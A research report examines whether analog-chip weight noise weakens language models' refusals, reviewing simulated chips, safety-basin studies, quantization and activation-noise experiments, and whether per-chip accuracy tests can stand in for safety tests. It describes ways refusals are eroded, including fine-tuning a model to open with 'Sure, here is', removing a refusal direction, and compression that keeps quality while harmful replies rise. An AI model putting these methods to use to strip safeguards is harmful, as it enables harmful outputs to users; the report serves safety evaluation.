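Büchel and colleagues let each model write up to 512 tokens per reply and had GPT-4 sort the replies into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal. For harmful prompts, only a full refusal counts as a refusal. For harmless prompts, a full or partial refusal counts as over-refusal. A partial refusal therefore counts against a model on both measures.

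The scoring could distort the results if noise makes a model write nonsense. Büchel and colleagues assume that GPT-4 classes a reply with no reasonable answer as a partial refusal. Nonsense in reply to a harmful request would then lower the refusal rate, even though it doesn't help the user. But nonsense would also raise the over-refusal rate, and Phi-3-mini's went down, so nonsense probably doesn't explain much of its fall in refusals. Llama's results are harder to interpret. Its over-refusal rate rose by 3.4 points while its IFEval score dropped sharply, which could mean more caution, more nonsense, or both.

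A judge with finer categories would help here. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses one with separate labels for gibberish, harmful replies, and replies that fail to refuse but give no direct harmful instructions.

GPT-4 also makes mistakes as a judge. Röttger and colleagues labelled the replies of five model set-ups by hand and compared their labels with GPT-4's. Llama 2 fully refused 99.5 per cent of the harmful prompts according to the hand labels, but 85 per cent according to GPT-4. Without its system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message), the figures were 97.5 and 72.5 per cent. For one model that refused little, GPT-4's figure was 3 percentage points too high.

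If GPT-4 made similar mistakes in Büchel and colleagues' tests, the true refusal rates are probably higher than those in the table. A larger concern is that the size of the error varied so much from model to model. If noise changed how Phi-3-mini words its refusals, some of the 8.7-point fall could come from GPT-4 failing to recognise them. Hand-labelling a few hundred replies would show whether this happened.

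Another possible source of error is randomness in the replies. Chat models often pick each token at random from the likely candidates, so the same chip can refuse a prompt once and answer it the next time. Büchel and colleagues don't give a sampling setting for XSTest, but they report a ± for every result that involves sampling, and the digital rows have no ±. The models therefore probably always picked the most likely token.

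Even if they did sample, chance would account for a standard deviation of at most about 3.1 points on 200 prompts at Phi-3-mini's average refusal rate. Most of Phi-3-mini's 6.7-point standard deviation would still come from differences between chips, as would most of Llama's 8.7. The spreads of the hardware-aware models are small enough that chance alone could produce them, so their chips might hardly differ in refusal rate.

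### What the test leaves out

Both models have fewer than 4 billion weights, so the results are weak evidence of how a far larger chat model would respond to the same noise.

The XSTest prompts are also mild. They contain no attempts to trick the model, so they can't detect a chip that refuses harmful requests only when they are worded plainly. Röttger and colleagues say the harmful prompts are not a comprehensive safety evaluation. They write that the set has "negative predictive power", meaning that a bad score reveals a weakness but a good score doesn't establish a general strength. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026) uses a broader set, SORRY-Bench, which has 450 clearly harmful prompts in 45 categories and 9,000 reworded versions of them.

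The refusal results for the unmodified models include only one hardware error, programming noise. For other benchmarks, Büchel and colleagues also simulated read noise, up to a year of conductance drift, programming noise at twice the measured strength, and noise from RRAM devices. They did not report refusals under any of these conditions, so the refusal rates apply at best to a freshly programmed chip. The noise model also comes from a single chip and leaves out shifts shared across a whole chip, so real chips could differ from each other more than the simulated ones do.

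The published averages don't show whether the ten chips failed on the same prompts. If they did, a developer could find the weak prompts on a few chips and train the model to refuse them, but this would not work if each chip failed on different prompts. The code is public, so anyone with the models could check. This would take little compute, since ten simulated chips generate at most 2.3 million tokens on XSTest. A thousand chips would need about 230 million, which is feasible for models of this size.

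Above all, no physical chip took part. Büchel and colleagues put deployment on real analog hardware outside the scope of their work.

### Later work

Since then, nobody appears to have published another test of refusals on real or simulated analog hardware. There also appear to be no published tests of honesty or of agents (models that carry out tasks with software tools) on such hardware. Research on language models under analog noise has grown quickly in 2026, but it mostly measures accuracy.

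The closest follow-up is *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators* (2026), which reuses the trained models and noise level of Büchel and colleagues. It compares language models by their average score on four multiple-choice tests. It also finds that its method for reducing the effect of noise works better on larger models, up to the 14-billion-weight Phi-4, than on small ones. This result can't establish whether refusals are also steadier in larger models.

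Other studies have overcome some of the limits of the 2025 simulation. *Selective KV Cache Protection for Noise-Resilient LLM Inference on Analog Compute-In-Memory Systems* (2026) bases its noise model on measurements of hundreds of chips, and tests language modelling, reasoning and mathematics. *Beyond Autoregression* (2026) reports measurements on a hybrid cluster of 16 analog chips. It finds that diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps, withstand 1.4 to 3 times as much weight noise as models that write token by token. Rahman and Qian (2026), in *Attention Under Attack*, examine how analog noise distorts attention in language models, which may eventually help explain changes in refusals.

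The nearest evidence on honesty and agents comes from faults in digital hardware. *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors* (2026) reports that random bit flips can make a language model produce false statements. *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) compares more than 2,400 normal agent runs with more than 4,300 runs with a random two-bit fault introduced into the weights. Agents often recovered from a faulty output and completed the task, but used more computation. A few faults caused subtle but meaningful errors while the agent otherwise behaved normally, and in some models and scenarios the faults changed security and alignment behaviour.

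A bit flip can change one weight enormously but leaves the rest unchanged, whereas programming noise shifts every weight, mostly by a little. The failure rates that Rubey and colleagues measured therefore can't serve as estimates for analog chips. But they also found that an agent can look normal while making a serious mistake. A short check that a chip works could miss such mistakes, which is a reason to test agents directly on analog hardware.

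## Why can small random weight errors change whether a model refuses?

The refusal rates of Büchel and colleagues' simulated chips varied a lot, although the typical error in a weight was only a few per cent of the largest weight. Such errors disturb the output of every layer, which shifts the model's scores for the first tokens of its reply. If refusing and complying have similar scores, the shift can give a different token the highest score. The model then continues the reply from that token, which can change whether it refuses.

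### From weight errors to token scores

Each output of a layer is a sum of inputs multiplied by weights. If the inputs are x_1, x_2 and so on, and each weight has an independent error with standard deviation σ, the error in the output has a standard deviation of

σ × √(x_1² + x_2² + …)

It may seem that errors should cancel in a sum of several thousand terms. They do, but the correct terms are also a mixture of positive and negative numbers, and they cancel about as much. For an input with no special relation to the weights, the correct output has a typical size of

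w_rms × √(x_1² + x_2² + …)

where w_rms is the root-mean-square weight (the square root of the average squared weight). The relative error of the output is therefore about σ / w_rms, however many terms there are. If the weight errors are 15 per cent as large as a typical weight, the output is typically off by 15 per cent. Training makes layers respond strongly to some patterns of input, and for those the correct output is larger and the relative error smaller.

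Each layer adds its own errors to those it receives. Rahman and Qian simulated analog noise in RoBERTa, a model that reads a text and picks out the answer to a question, and compared its attention with and without the noise. The difference grew with depth, and attention mostly became more diffuse. RoBERTa lost 6 points on question answering but only 2 on classifying sentences, which depends less on finding exact words.

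Noise in a model's activations, the outputs of its layers, can also weaken refusals. In *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails*, Shahani and colleagues (2025) added random noise to the activations of several open models, and harmful outputs rose by up to 27 per cent. This supports one step in the explanation of how weight errors change refusals, that disturbed activations can make a model refuse less. But the 27 per cent figure can't be used as an estimate for chips, because programming noise disturbs the activations in a way that depends on the input and is identical each time the same input is given.

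After the last layer, the model turns its scores into a probability for each possible next token. An error changes the choice more easily when the margin is small. *Beyond Autoregression* defines the margin as the log-probability of one token minus that of its most probable alternative. If a model gives 60 per cent to a token that begins a refusal and 40 per cent to one that begins an answer, the margin is ln(60/40), or about 0.41. With 99 per cent against 1 per cent, it is about 4.6.

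The largest fall in margin that *Beyond Autoregression* reports from weight noise in a diffusion language model is 0.54. That would reverse the 60–40 choice but only change the 99–1 choice to about 98–2. Most weight errors therefore change a model's confidence but not its answer, and the prompts at risk are those on which the digital model was already close to undecided.

### How one changed token becomes a different answer

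Most chat models are autoregressive, meaning they write one token at a time without changing earlier ones. If noise changes the first word of a reply from "I" (as in "I can't help with that") to "Here", the model computes every later token as a continuation of "Here" and can comply without any further error.

*Beyond Autoregression* tested how much early commitment matters by using diffusion models, which fill in a masked passage over many rounds. The experiment changed only when the model had to fix a token for good, keeping the prompt, the weight errors and the number of rounds the same. In a model with 45 million weights, the mismatch in the text after that point was 0.835 if the model had to fix the token in the first round and 0.265 if it could wait eight rounds. A model with 125 million weights gave similar results (0.85 and 0.30). Drawing new weight errors in every round gave no systematic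 advantage over keeping the same ones, so the benefit of waiting doesn't come from averaging out the errors.

The same effect probably contributes to a large loss of accuracy on analog hardware. *Beyond Autoregression* ran the attention and feed-forward multiplications of two models with 8 billion weights on analog flash chips and the rest digitally. The autoregressive model, Llama-3-8B, fell from 74.8 to 51.2 per cent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The diffusion model, LLaDA-8B, fell from 70.2 to 62.8 per cent.

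This kind of cascade probably affects refusals less than mathematics, because a worked solution has many tokens where an error can make the answer wrong. If a solution has 100 such tokens and each has a 0.4 per cent chance of error, about a third of solutions will be wrong, which is close to the share that Llama-3-8B lost. A refusal depends mostly on the few tokens that open the reply, so there are fewer places for it to go wrong, but one error there can reverse the whole answer.

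An experiment that changed a model's weights through training, rather than random error, shows how much the first words of a reply matter for refusal. In *Unveiling the Basin-Like Loss Landscape in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained the chat model Qwen2.5-7B on harmful examples for only ten steps. The model learned to begin its replies with "Sure, here is", and its refusals dropped sharply, while its scores on mathematics, coding and general knowledge held steady.

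### Where refusals sit in the weights

If refusals depended on a particular part of the model, errors in that part would affect them most. Rahman and Qian added noise to one type of component at a time, and accuracy fell most when the noise was in the attention layers' query, key and value projections, the weight matrices that determine which words the model attends to and what it takes from them. Feed-forward layers, which process each word's representation separately, were more robust. The models they tested classify text or find answers in it, so the tests measured accuracy and not refusals.

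Research on refusals points to the feed-forward layers instead. In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) took pairs of models with the same architecture, one with safety training and one without. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into the other and counted the refusals this produced. Their largest test used 100 harmful prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the other answered. Copying all the feed-forward weights produced 61 refusals, and copying all the attention weights produced 8.

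The two results are compatible because they answer different questions. Zong and colleagues found where safety training stored most of the change that makes a model refuse. Noise in the attention weights could still prevent a refusal by corrupting the information that reaches the feed-forward layers. Attention may also contribute more directly. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) proposes a refusal circuit in which some attention heads detect a harmful request, others promote a refusal, and a set of "safety neurons" works with them.

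Among the feed-forward weights, those in layers 8 to 11 seemed the most important. Zong and colleagues searched for the best order to copy blocks of four layers, and this block came first in all six searches, which covered two pairs of models and three sets of prompts. But copying this block alone produced only 13 refusals out of 100. Copying six of the seven blocks produced 64, slightly more than copying all seven, so the effects of the blocks don't simply add up. Protecting only layers 8 to 11 from noise would probably leave much of the refusal behaviour exposed.

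Zong and colleagues suggest that this concentration explains why small, targeted changes to a model can remove its refusals, but that doesn't imply that small random changes can too. They cite Wei and colleagues (2024), who found that about 3 per cent of the parameters were critical to safety. That is 210 million weights in a model with 7 billion, and random errors in so many weights rarely push in the same harmful direction.

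Another kind of concentration may matter more for chips, in which refusals of many different prompts depend on a few shared internal signals. Zong and colleagues also describe a finding by Arditi and colleagues (2024) that a single direction in a model's activations largely controls whether it refuses. Removing that direction suppresses refusals, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests. Later researchers have argued that there are several such directions. In either case, a chip whose errors slightly weaken the shared signals would become less likely to refuse each of the prompts that depend on them.

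The spread between the simulated chips supports this explanation. If weight errors affected each of the 200 harmful XSTest prompts independently, different chips would lose different refusals, but their totals would be similar. The standard deviation between chips would be at most the 3.1 points that randomness in the replies could cause. It was more than twice that for both unmodified models, so some chips must have been more likely to comply across many prompts at once.

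Phi-3-mini's over-refusal rate fell along with its refusal rate, as expected if both depend on the same signals. Zong and colleagues found the same link when refusals increased. The feed-forward weights that led to 61 refusals of harmful prompts also led to 33 refusals of 100 harmless ones, whereas the attention weights led to only 2.

### The safety basin

Studies of larger chat models seem to contradict the idea that small random errors affect refusals. In *Navigating the Safety Landscape*, Peng, Chen and colleagues (2024) moved the weights of four models with 7 or 8 billion weights in random directions and tested refusals along the way. The refusal rate hardly changed close to the original weights, a region they named the safety basin, but beyond a certain distance it dropped steeply, almost all at once.

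Their method resembles simulating a series of chips with more and more noise. They drew a random number for every weight from a bell curve and rescaled the numbers in each layer so that together they had the same norm as the layer's weights. (The norm is the square root of the sum of the squares.) They then added a multiple of this random direction to the model:

new weights = original weights + α × random direction

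At α = 0.1, the change to each layer is a tenth as large as the layer. Scaling the noise to each layer prevents layers with small weights from being changed disproportionately. At each value of α, the model received 80 prompts from AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful instructions, and a keyword search counted the replies that contained a refusal.

A model at the edge of the basin can stop refusing while it still answers other questions correctly. Peng and colleagues print replies from Llama-2-7B-chat at five points along one random direction. At α = −0.25, the model correctly solved a sum about a company's spending but also began to write a guide to creating computer viruses. At +0.25, it refused to help with the viruses but gave a confused answer to the sum. It produced gibberish at both −0.5 and +0.5. The errors at −0.25 and +0.25 are the same size with opposite signs, so two chips with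 equally large errors could differ in whether they refuse.

Peng and colleagues also found a similar basin when a safety classifier, Llama Guard 2, judged the replies, and when they used a second set of prompts covering 11 kinds of prohibited use. But the system prompt mattered a great deal for some models. Each model's score is its average safety under these random changes, out of 100. Without its default system prompt, Mistral-7B-instruct-v0.1 fell from 74 to 21, while Llama-2-7B-chat fell only from 85 to 81. An evaluator who simulates chips therefore needs to use the system prompt that the deployed model will have.

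Chen and colleagues extended this work to mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and found basins there too. Peng and colleagues had seen capability decline gradually, without a flat floor. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to scoring. The curve is smooth when a test scores the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, but it has a flat floor when the test scores only whether the written answer is correct, because confidence can fall somewhat before any answer changes. Within the basin, the wording often changed even when the final answer did not.

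Larger models also had wider basins. Chen and colleagues found no clear basin in a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion weights, a clear one in the 7-billion-weight model, and one nearly twice as wide in the 32-billion-weight model. Peng and colleagues found a wider basin in the 13-billion-weight version of Llama 2 than in the 7-billion-weight version. Easier tasks tended to have wider basins than harder ones.

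A basin plotted along a few random directions could mislead, since a model with billions of weights has vastly more directions than that. Chen and colleagues therefore used 100,000 random samples to estimate how many directions are flat. For Qwen2.5-7B, they state with 99 per cent confidence that more than 90 per cent of directions leave the AdvBench score exactly unchanged at σ = 0.01, and more than 65 per cent do at σ = 0.02, where σ is the standard deviation of the error added to every weight. The remaining directions may be harmful, and even a very small step in a direction chosen to do as much damage as possible destroys refusals.

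The values of σ in this result are probably ten times too large. In the paper's raw results for the same model, the coding score falls from 0.88 to zero by σ = 0.006, and the safety score is exactly constant only up to σ = 0.001. The main text gives the size of the safety basin as 0.003, while the appendix gives 0.03 for what appears to be the same setting. If the confidence test has a misplaced decimal point, the claim about 90 per cent of directions applies to σ = 0.001, which fits the other results.

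### How large is chip noise on this scale?

Comparing these basins with analog chips requires a common unit. The α of Peng and colleagues is the size of the error relative to the size of the weights. For a layer with n weights, the norm of the errors is about √n × σ and the norm of the weights is √n × w_rms. The number of weights cancels:

relative noise = σ / w_rms

Chip designers usually state σ as a fraction γ of the largest weight, w_max, because the largest weight has to fit within the range of conductances that a device can hold. Substituting σ = γ × w_max gives

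relative noise = γ × w_max / w_rms

If γ = 0.03 and the largest weight is five times the root-mean-square weight, the relative noise is 0.15, so an error of 3 per cent of the largest weight is 15 per cent of a typical weight.

The ratio of 5 is an assumption, and the result depends heavily on it. If the weights followed a bell curve and the chip scaled each column of 3,000 weights separately, the largest weight would be about 3.6 times the root-mean-square weight, and the relative noise would be 0.11. If a few outliers made the ratio 10, the relative noise would be 0.30. The 3 per cent error is also a simplification. In the noise model of Büchel and colleagues, it is roughly the typical error for weights at 5 per cent of the maximum, and larger weights have larger errors, so for a ratio of 5, 0.15 is more likely to be too low than too high.

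The flash chips in *Beyond Autoregression* had about the same level of noise. In the paper's noise model, each error is proportional to its weight, so the constant of proportionality is the relative noise. It was 0.15 for the hardware tests.

Chen and colleagues don't report the root-mean-square weight of Qwen2.5-7B, which is needed to convert their σ. The table uses an assumed value of 0.02, a plausible order of magnitude for a model of this size.

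| Relative noise | Model | What happened | Source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| about 0.05, if w_rms is 0.02 | Qwen2.5-7B | no change in safety on AdvBench | Chen and colleagues |
| about 0.15, if w_rms is 0.02 | Qwen2.5-7B | average safety score on AdvBench of at least 0.9 | Chen and colleagues |
| 0.15 | Llama-3-8B | mathematics score fell from 74.8 to 51.2 per cent | *Beyond Autoregression* |
| 0.25 | Llama-2-7B-chat | complied with a harmful request in one direction, refused in the opposite one | Peng and colleagues |
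| 0.50 | Llama-2-7B-chat | gibberish | Peng and colleagues |

On these figures, a typical chip running a model with 7 billion weights is probably outside the perfectly flat part of the basin but not past the basin's edge. The safety margin is not large, because doubling the noise to 0.30 would take a chip beyond the point at which Llama-2-7B-chat complied in one direction, and outlier weights alone could do that.

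### Why did refusals vary so much if the basin is flat?

The basin studies suggest that, at a relative noise of 0.15, models would still refuse most plainly harmful requests. Yet Phi-3-mini's average refusal rate on XSTest fell by 8.7 points, and both unmodified models varied widely between chips. The results probably differ partly because the two kinds of study used very different prompts.

The models in the basin studies refused nearly all AdvBench prompts before their weights were altered. The four models that Peng and colleagues tested failed to refuse between 0.2 and 2.5 per cent of its 520 harmful prompts. But the digital Phi-3-mini failed to refuse 18 per cent of the harmful XSTest prompts, and Llama-3.2-1B failed to refuse 23 per cent. A model that fails to refuse about a fifth of a set of prompts probably only just refuses many of the others.

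Suppose that each prompt has a refusal margin, that the model refuses when the margin is above zero, and that the margins in a set of prompts follow a bell curve. If the model refuses 82 per cent of the prompts, the average margin is about 0.92 standard deviations above zero. Noise that lowered every margin by about 0.29 standard deviations would reduce the refusal rate to 73.3 per cent, as happened to Phi-3-mini on average.

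If the digital model refuses 99.5 per cent of an easier set of prompts with the same spread of margins, the same shift lowers the refusal rate only to 98.9 per cent. On 80 prompts, that is a loss of about half a refusal, which would barely show on a graph. A chip one standard deviation worse than average would refuse about 67 per cent of the XSTest prompts but still 98 per cent of the easier ones.

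This model could also explain the steep edge of the basin. If the margins on AdvBench are all large and similar, refusals persist until the noise is nearly strong enough to overcome them, and then most disappear together. If the margins on XSTest vary more relative to their average, refusals there would disappear gradually. The assumption of a shared shift is reasonable given how much the chips varied, but nobody has measured the margins.

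How refusals are counted may add to the difference. A keyword search counts a reply as a refusal if it contains a typical refusal phrase, even if the model then gives some help. Büchel and colleagues counted only full refusals of harmful prompts. Noise that turned full refusals into partial ones would lower the refusal rate they measured but might not change a rate measured by keyword search.

Model size is another likely cause. Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B are both larger than the Qwen model that had no clear basin and smaller than the 7-billion-parameter one that did. Llama, the smaller of the two, also varied more between chips (a standard deviation of 8.7, compared with 6.7 for Phi), as we would expect if size matters. However, with only ten chips per model, that difference could easily be chance. The two models also come from different developers, so something other than size could explain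 it.

Outlier weights could have made things worse by raising the relative noise. Peng and colleagues scaled their noise to the overall size of each layer's weights, so outliers had little effect on the noise. On a chip, the largest weight sets the scale, so one very large weight increases the errors of all the weights that share its scale. Two models of the same size on the same hardware could therefore have quite different relative noise. This explanation is the easiest to check, because anyone can calculate the ratio of the largest to the root-mean-square weight from both models' published weights.

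Of these explanations, the difference in prompts has the most support, because it accounts for both the large spread on XSTest and the flat floor on AdvBench with the same amount of noise. It doesn't rule out the others, and small models probably have smaller margins on all prompts. Running AdvBench on the simulated chips that produced the XSTest results would help separate the explanations. If nearly all the chips refused nearly all of AdvBench, borderline prompts would be the main cause of the spread on XSTest. If AdvBench refusals also varied widely, the noise must have brought these small models close to the edge of their basins, and even their refusals of blatantly harmful requests would depend on the chip.

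## Can an accuracy test on each chip stand in for a safety test?

Factories will probably test each analog chip after writing a model onto it. The easiest test to automate is a short set of questions with known answers, because a program can mark them, whereas refusals need a judge. A factory could skip the refusal test if accuracy and refusals rose and fell together from chip to chip, but nobody appears to have published a measurement of whether they do. Indirect evidence comes from simulations of analog noise and from studies of compressed models on digital hardware.

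### How accuracy falls under analog noise

Büchel and colleagues simulated chip noise, which lowered Phi-3-mini's average score on nine accuracy benchmarks from 70.0 to 62.0 per cent, and Llama-3.2-1B's from 45.5 to 35.7. The losses varied widely between benchmarks. Phi-3-mini fell from 79.9 to 58.5 per cent on the GSM8K mathematics problems, but only from 91.1 to 89.0 on ARC-Easy, a set of multiple-choice science questions.

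The spread between chips also varied by benchmark. Across the ten simulated chips, Phi-3-mini's scores had a standard deviation of 8.1 points on GSM8K and 1.1 on ARC-Easy. With 100 questions, the standard error of a GSM8K score is at most 4.9 points, so a short mathematics test would still roughly separate the better chips from the worse ones. On ARC-Easy, the standard error can reach 3.1 points, about three times the spread between chips, so the ranking would be mostly due to chance.

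Llama's chips would be harder to sort by accuracy. Their scores varied by only 1.7 points on GSM8K and by at most 3.1 on any of the nine benchmarks, although their refusal rates varied by 8.7 points. Accuracy differences this small would hardly show up in a short test, so it couldn't be used to find the chips that refuse least.

In *Can We Trust LLMs on Memristors?*, Wu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) at the University of Hong Kong simulated language models reasoning on memristors, a family of memory devices that includes RRAM. They divided each weight matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and added an independent, normally distributed error to every weight, with a standard deviation of between 0.5 and 2 per cent of the largest weight in the block. They also imitated stuck devices by randomly flipping bits in the stored weights. This is a poor imitation, since a stuck analog device would sit at one end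 of its range, but it matters little here because bit flipping alone lowered the smallest model's mathematics score only from 51.5 to 47.5 per cent.

The table shows their results, in per cent, without noise and at the highest noise level. GPQA-Diamond consists of hard multiple-choice science questions, and MATH-500 has 500 mathematics problems.

| Model | IFEval (instructions) | GPQA-Diamond | MATH-500 |
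| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 57.1 → 39.8 | 27.0 → 14.7 | 51.5 → 11.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 67.1 → 40.9 | 29.9 → 10.5 | 74.0 → 19.0 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 50.0 → 39.9 | 23.2 → 17.4 | 15.8 → 7.6 |

Llama-3.2-1B fell about 10 points on IFEval, close to the 12-point drop that Büchel and colleagues found with a different noise model. The similarity gives some reassurance about both simulations.

Guessing among the four options on GPQA-Diamond would score 25 per cent, so the lower scores under noise mean that many replies contained no usable answer. Wu and colleagues likewise found that more mathematics replies failed to reach a final answer as the noise grew. These benchmarks therefore partly measure whether a model can finish a long reply in the right format. A refusal depends much less on that ability because it can be a single sentence.

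Measurements on physical chips also suggest that the choice of test matters. On the flash chips in *Beyond Autoregression*, Llama-3-8B lost nearly a third of its score on GSM8K, a mathematics test. The same hardware raised the loss, or error in predicting ordinary text, by only 1.1 per cent in an autoregressive model with 45 million weights. The two models differ too much in size for a close comparison, but a text-prediction test would probably miss damage that a mathematics test reveals.

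### How closely would accuracy have to track refusals?

In simulations by Büchel and colleagues, Phi-3-mini and Llama-3.2-1B lost similar amounts of accuracy, but only Phi-3-mini's refusal rate clearly fell. A factory therefore couldn't measure how much accuracy one model can lose before its refusal rate falls, then apply that limit to another model. It might still find a rule that works for all chips carrying the same model.

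Selecting chips by accuracy alone would work only if accuracy and refusals were very strongly correlated. Suppose a factory wants every chip to refuse at least 70 per cent of the harmful XSTest prompts, a threshold that about 31 per cent of unmodified Phi-3-mini chips would miss. It tests only accuracy and ships the more accurate half. If accuracy and refusals were unrelated, about 31 per cent of the shipped chips would still fail. Assuming that both scores follow bell curves, about 17 per cent would fail with a correlation of 0.5, and about 2 per cent with a correlation of 0.9. Even then, the factory would have had to discard or rewrite half its chips.

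Researchers could measure the correlation between scores on the two tests now by running both on each simulated chip with the same random errors in its weights. Ten chips would be too few, because if the measured correlation were 0.6, the true value could plausibly lie anywhere from about zero to 0.9. With a hundred chips and the same measured correlation, the range would narrow to between about 0.46 and 0.71.

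### Compressed models that keep their quality but lose refusals

There is much more evidence from digital hardware on whether reply quality and refusals can change independently, because developers routinely compress models and check that the replies are still good. Four studies compared compressed models with the originals on both quality and refusals.

*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested 51 combinations of six models and various number formats. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applied four quantization methods to two chat models.

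In *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026) kept the weights unchanged and rounded the values in the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for text the model has already processed. They counted refusals prompt by prompt. For example, if the original model refuses 500 harmful requests and the compressed model complies with 76 of them, the compressed model has lost 15.2 per cent of the original's refusals.

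*Activation Approximations Can Incur Safety Vulnerabilities Even in Aligned LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests shortcuts that make a model's activations less exact, as well as random noise added to the activations.

The table gives some of the clearest cases. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, so lower is better. MT-Bench grades replies out of 10.

| What changed | Model | Quality | Safety | Source |
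| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| weights rounded to 4 bits (GPTQ) | Llama-3.2-1B | similarity to reference texts up 8.5 points | refusal rate down 68.2 points | Kadadekar |
| further training for 4-bit weights | Llama-2-7B-chat | MT-Bench 6.65 → 6.71 | harmful replies 0.3 → 16.9% | *Q-resafe* |
| cache rounded to 4 bits | Mistral-7B | perplexity up 3% | 15.2% of refusals lost | Xu and colleagues |
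| cache rounded to 3 bits | Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity up to 31.0 | 1.7% of refusals lost | Xu and colleagues |
| half the activations set to zero | Llama-3.1-8B | perplexity 8.05 → 8.57 | harmful replies 0.2 → 57.1% | Zhang and colleagues |
| random noise in activations | Llama-2-7B-chat | perplexity 7.84 → 7.91 | harmful replies 1.3 → 56.7% | Zhang and colleagues |

The fourth row shows the opposite failure. The model's text prediction deteriorated badly, so it would have failed a quality test, but its refusals hardly changed.

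Kadadekar looked for combinations in which quality stayed within 2 points of the original, or improved, while the refusal rate fell by at least 10 points. Nine of the 51 combinations met both conditions, and their refusal rates fell by 12 to 68 points. All nine still met the conditions after a second judge, Claude Sonnet 4, relabelled 11,470 replies.

Seven of these nine failures were among the 11 combinations that used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular methods for rounding weights to 4 bits. None were among the 22 that used GGUF, another common format, at 4 to 8 bits. A developer who had tested only GGUF models at those precisions could reasonably have concluded that quality was a good guide to safety.

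Kadadekar also paired each quality measure with each safety measure, and in all 36 pairs the correlation was positive for some models and negative for others. This fits a weak or absent relationship, but it doesn't establish that the relationship truly reverses between models, because nearly all the pairs would have mixed signs even if quality and safety were unrelated. Each model's correlation would then be equally likely to be positive or negative, and all six would have the same sign only one time in 32. Kadadekar treats the nine failures, rather than these correlations, as the decisive evidence.

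The quality measures are a limitation. Kadadekar's measures mostly score how closely a reply resembles a reference text. Rounding to 4 bits is unlikely to have made Llama-3.2-1B more capable, so its 8.5-point gain may reflect a change in style or length. In *Q-resafe*, the model whose MT-Bench score rose slightly fell from 71.4 to 66.5 on a second quality test, AlpacaEval. Xu and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues relied mainly on perplexity. None of the comparisons in the table used a dedicated mathematics test. Mathematics seems to be among the abilities most sensitive to analog noise, so such a test might give earlier warning than these measures did.

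One experiment in *Q-resafe* separates quality from safety more cleanly because it involved no further training. The researchers varied the settings for randomly choosing each token, which can make a model give harmful replies. Under one setting, Llama-2-7B-chat gave harmful replies to 25.1 per cent of requests at full precision and to 42.4 per cent after AWQ rounded its weights to 4 bits. When the researchers kept the weights that mattered most for safety at 16 bits, the share fell to 25.0 per cent. The two compressed versions scored 6.51 and 6.52 on MT-Bench, so that quality test could not have distinguished them.

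### Random noise in the activations

Of all these experiments, Zhang and colleagues' test with random noise is the closest to analog hardware. They drew the noise from bell curves and similar distributions, added it in the feed-forward layers of ten chat models, and raised its level step by step. Harmful replies became more common up to a point, then almost disappeared because the models started to write nonsense. The random-noise row in the table shows the worst case for Llama-2-7B-chat, at the noise level where it produced the most harmful replies.

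Perplexity gave poor warning of harmful replies in some models but not in others. Phi-3-mini's rate of harmful replies rose from zero to 82.6 per cent at its worst level, but its perplexity also rose from 6.7 to 24.8, which any quality check should catch. Zhang and colleagues write that Llama-3.1-8B reached a rate of 69.2 per cent with almost no effect on its usefulness, yet its perplexity nearly doubled, from 8.05 to 14.79. Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen2.5-32B are better examples of perplexity giving poor warning. Qwen2.5-32B's rate of harmful replies rose from zero to 37.5 per cent while its perplexity rose only from 5.74 to 5.81.

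If analog chips behave the same way, an accuracy test would reliably reject chips that produce nonsense, which are also useless to an attacker. It might pass chips with moderate errors, which would still write fluently but refuse less often.

Xu and colleagues propose a reason why refusals can fail first. Perplexity depends on the whole of a model's internal representation, whereas refusals depend on a few directions within it. They write the signal-to-noise ratio in those directions as

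SNR_refusal = α × SNR_whole

where α is the strength of the refusal signal per dimension, as a share of the average. If α is 0.01 and the signal is 1,000 times stronger than the noise overall, it is only 10 times stronger in the refusal directions. Xu and colleagues put α at between 0.001 and 0.01 because such values would account for the gap they observed, so the explanation is a plausible hypothesis and not yet a confirmed mechanism.

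This reasoning applies to random weight errors as well as rounding. Random errors also spread over all the directions of a layer's output, so they would obscure a weak signal before a strong one. But Zhang and colleagues found that noise in the first few layers harmed safety the most, and Wu and colleagues found that mathematics also depended heavily on the early layers. A chip with unusually large errors there might lose both safety and mathematical ability, which would make accuracy a better guide to safety.

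### Does the comparison with rounding hold?

Rounding gives every copy of a model the same errors, so the quantization studies, which compare models and formats, can't show how chips differ from one another. A manufacturer needs to know whether, among chips with the same model and the same amount of noise, the less accurate ones also refuse harmful requests less often. Even if quality and safety were completely unrelated across formats, that wouldn't show whether they are related across chips.

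The quantization methods GPTQ and AWQ use sample text to choose rounding that preserves the model's ordinary output, which may be why quality held up so well while refusals fell. Programming noise isn't adjusted in this way, so it may damage accuracy and refusals more evenly. Hardware-aware training could make the damage uneven again, however, because Büchel and colleagues trained their models to reproduce the original model's predictions on general text, not specifically its refusals.

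A model's tolerance of rounding is a poor guide to its tolerance of analog noise. Büchel and colleagues compressed Phi-3-mini to 4 bits with a method called SpinQuant, and its average accuracy was still 67.6 per cent. Simulated chip noise reduced that to 43.7 per cent, while the uncompressed model scored 62.0 per cent under the same noise.

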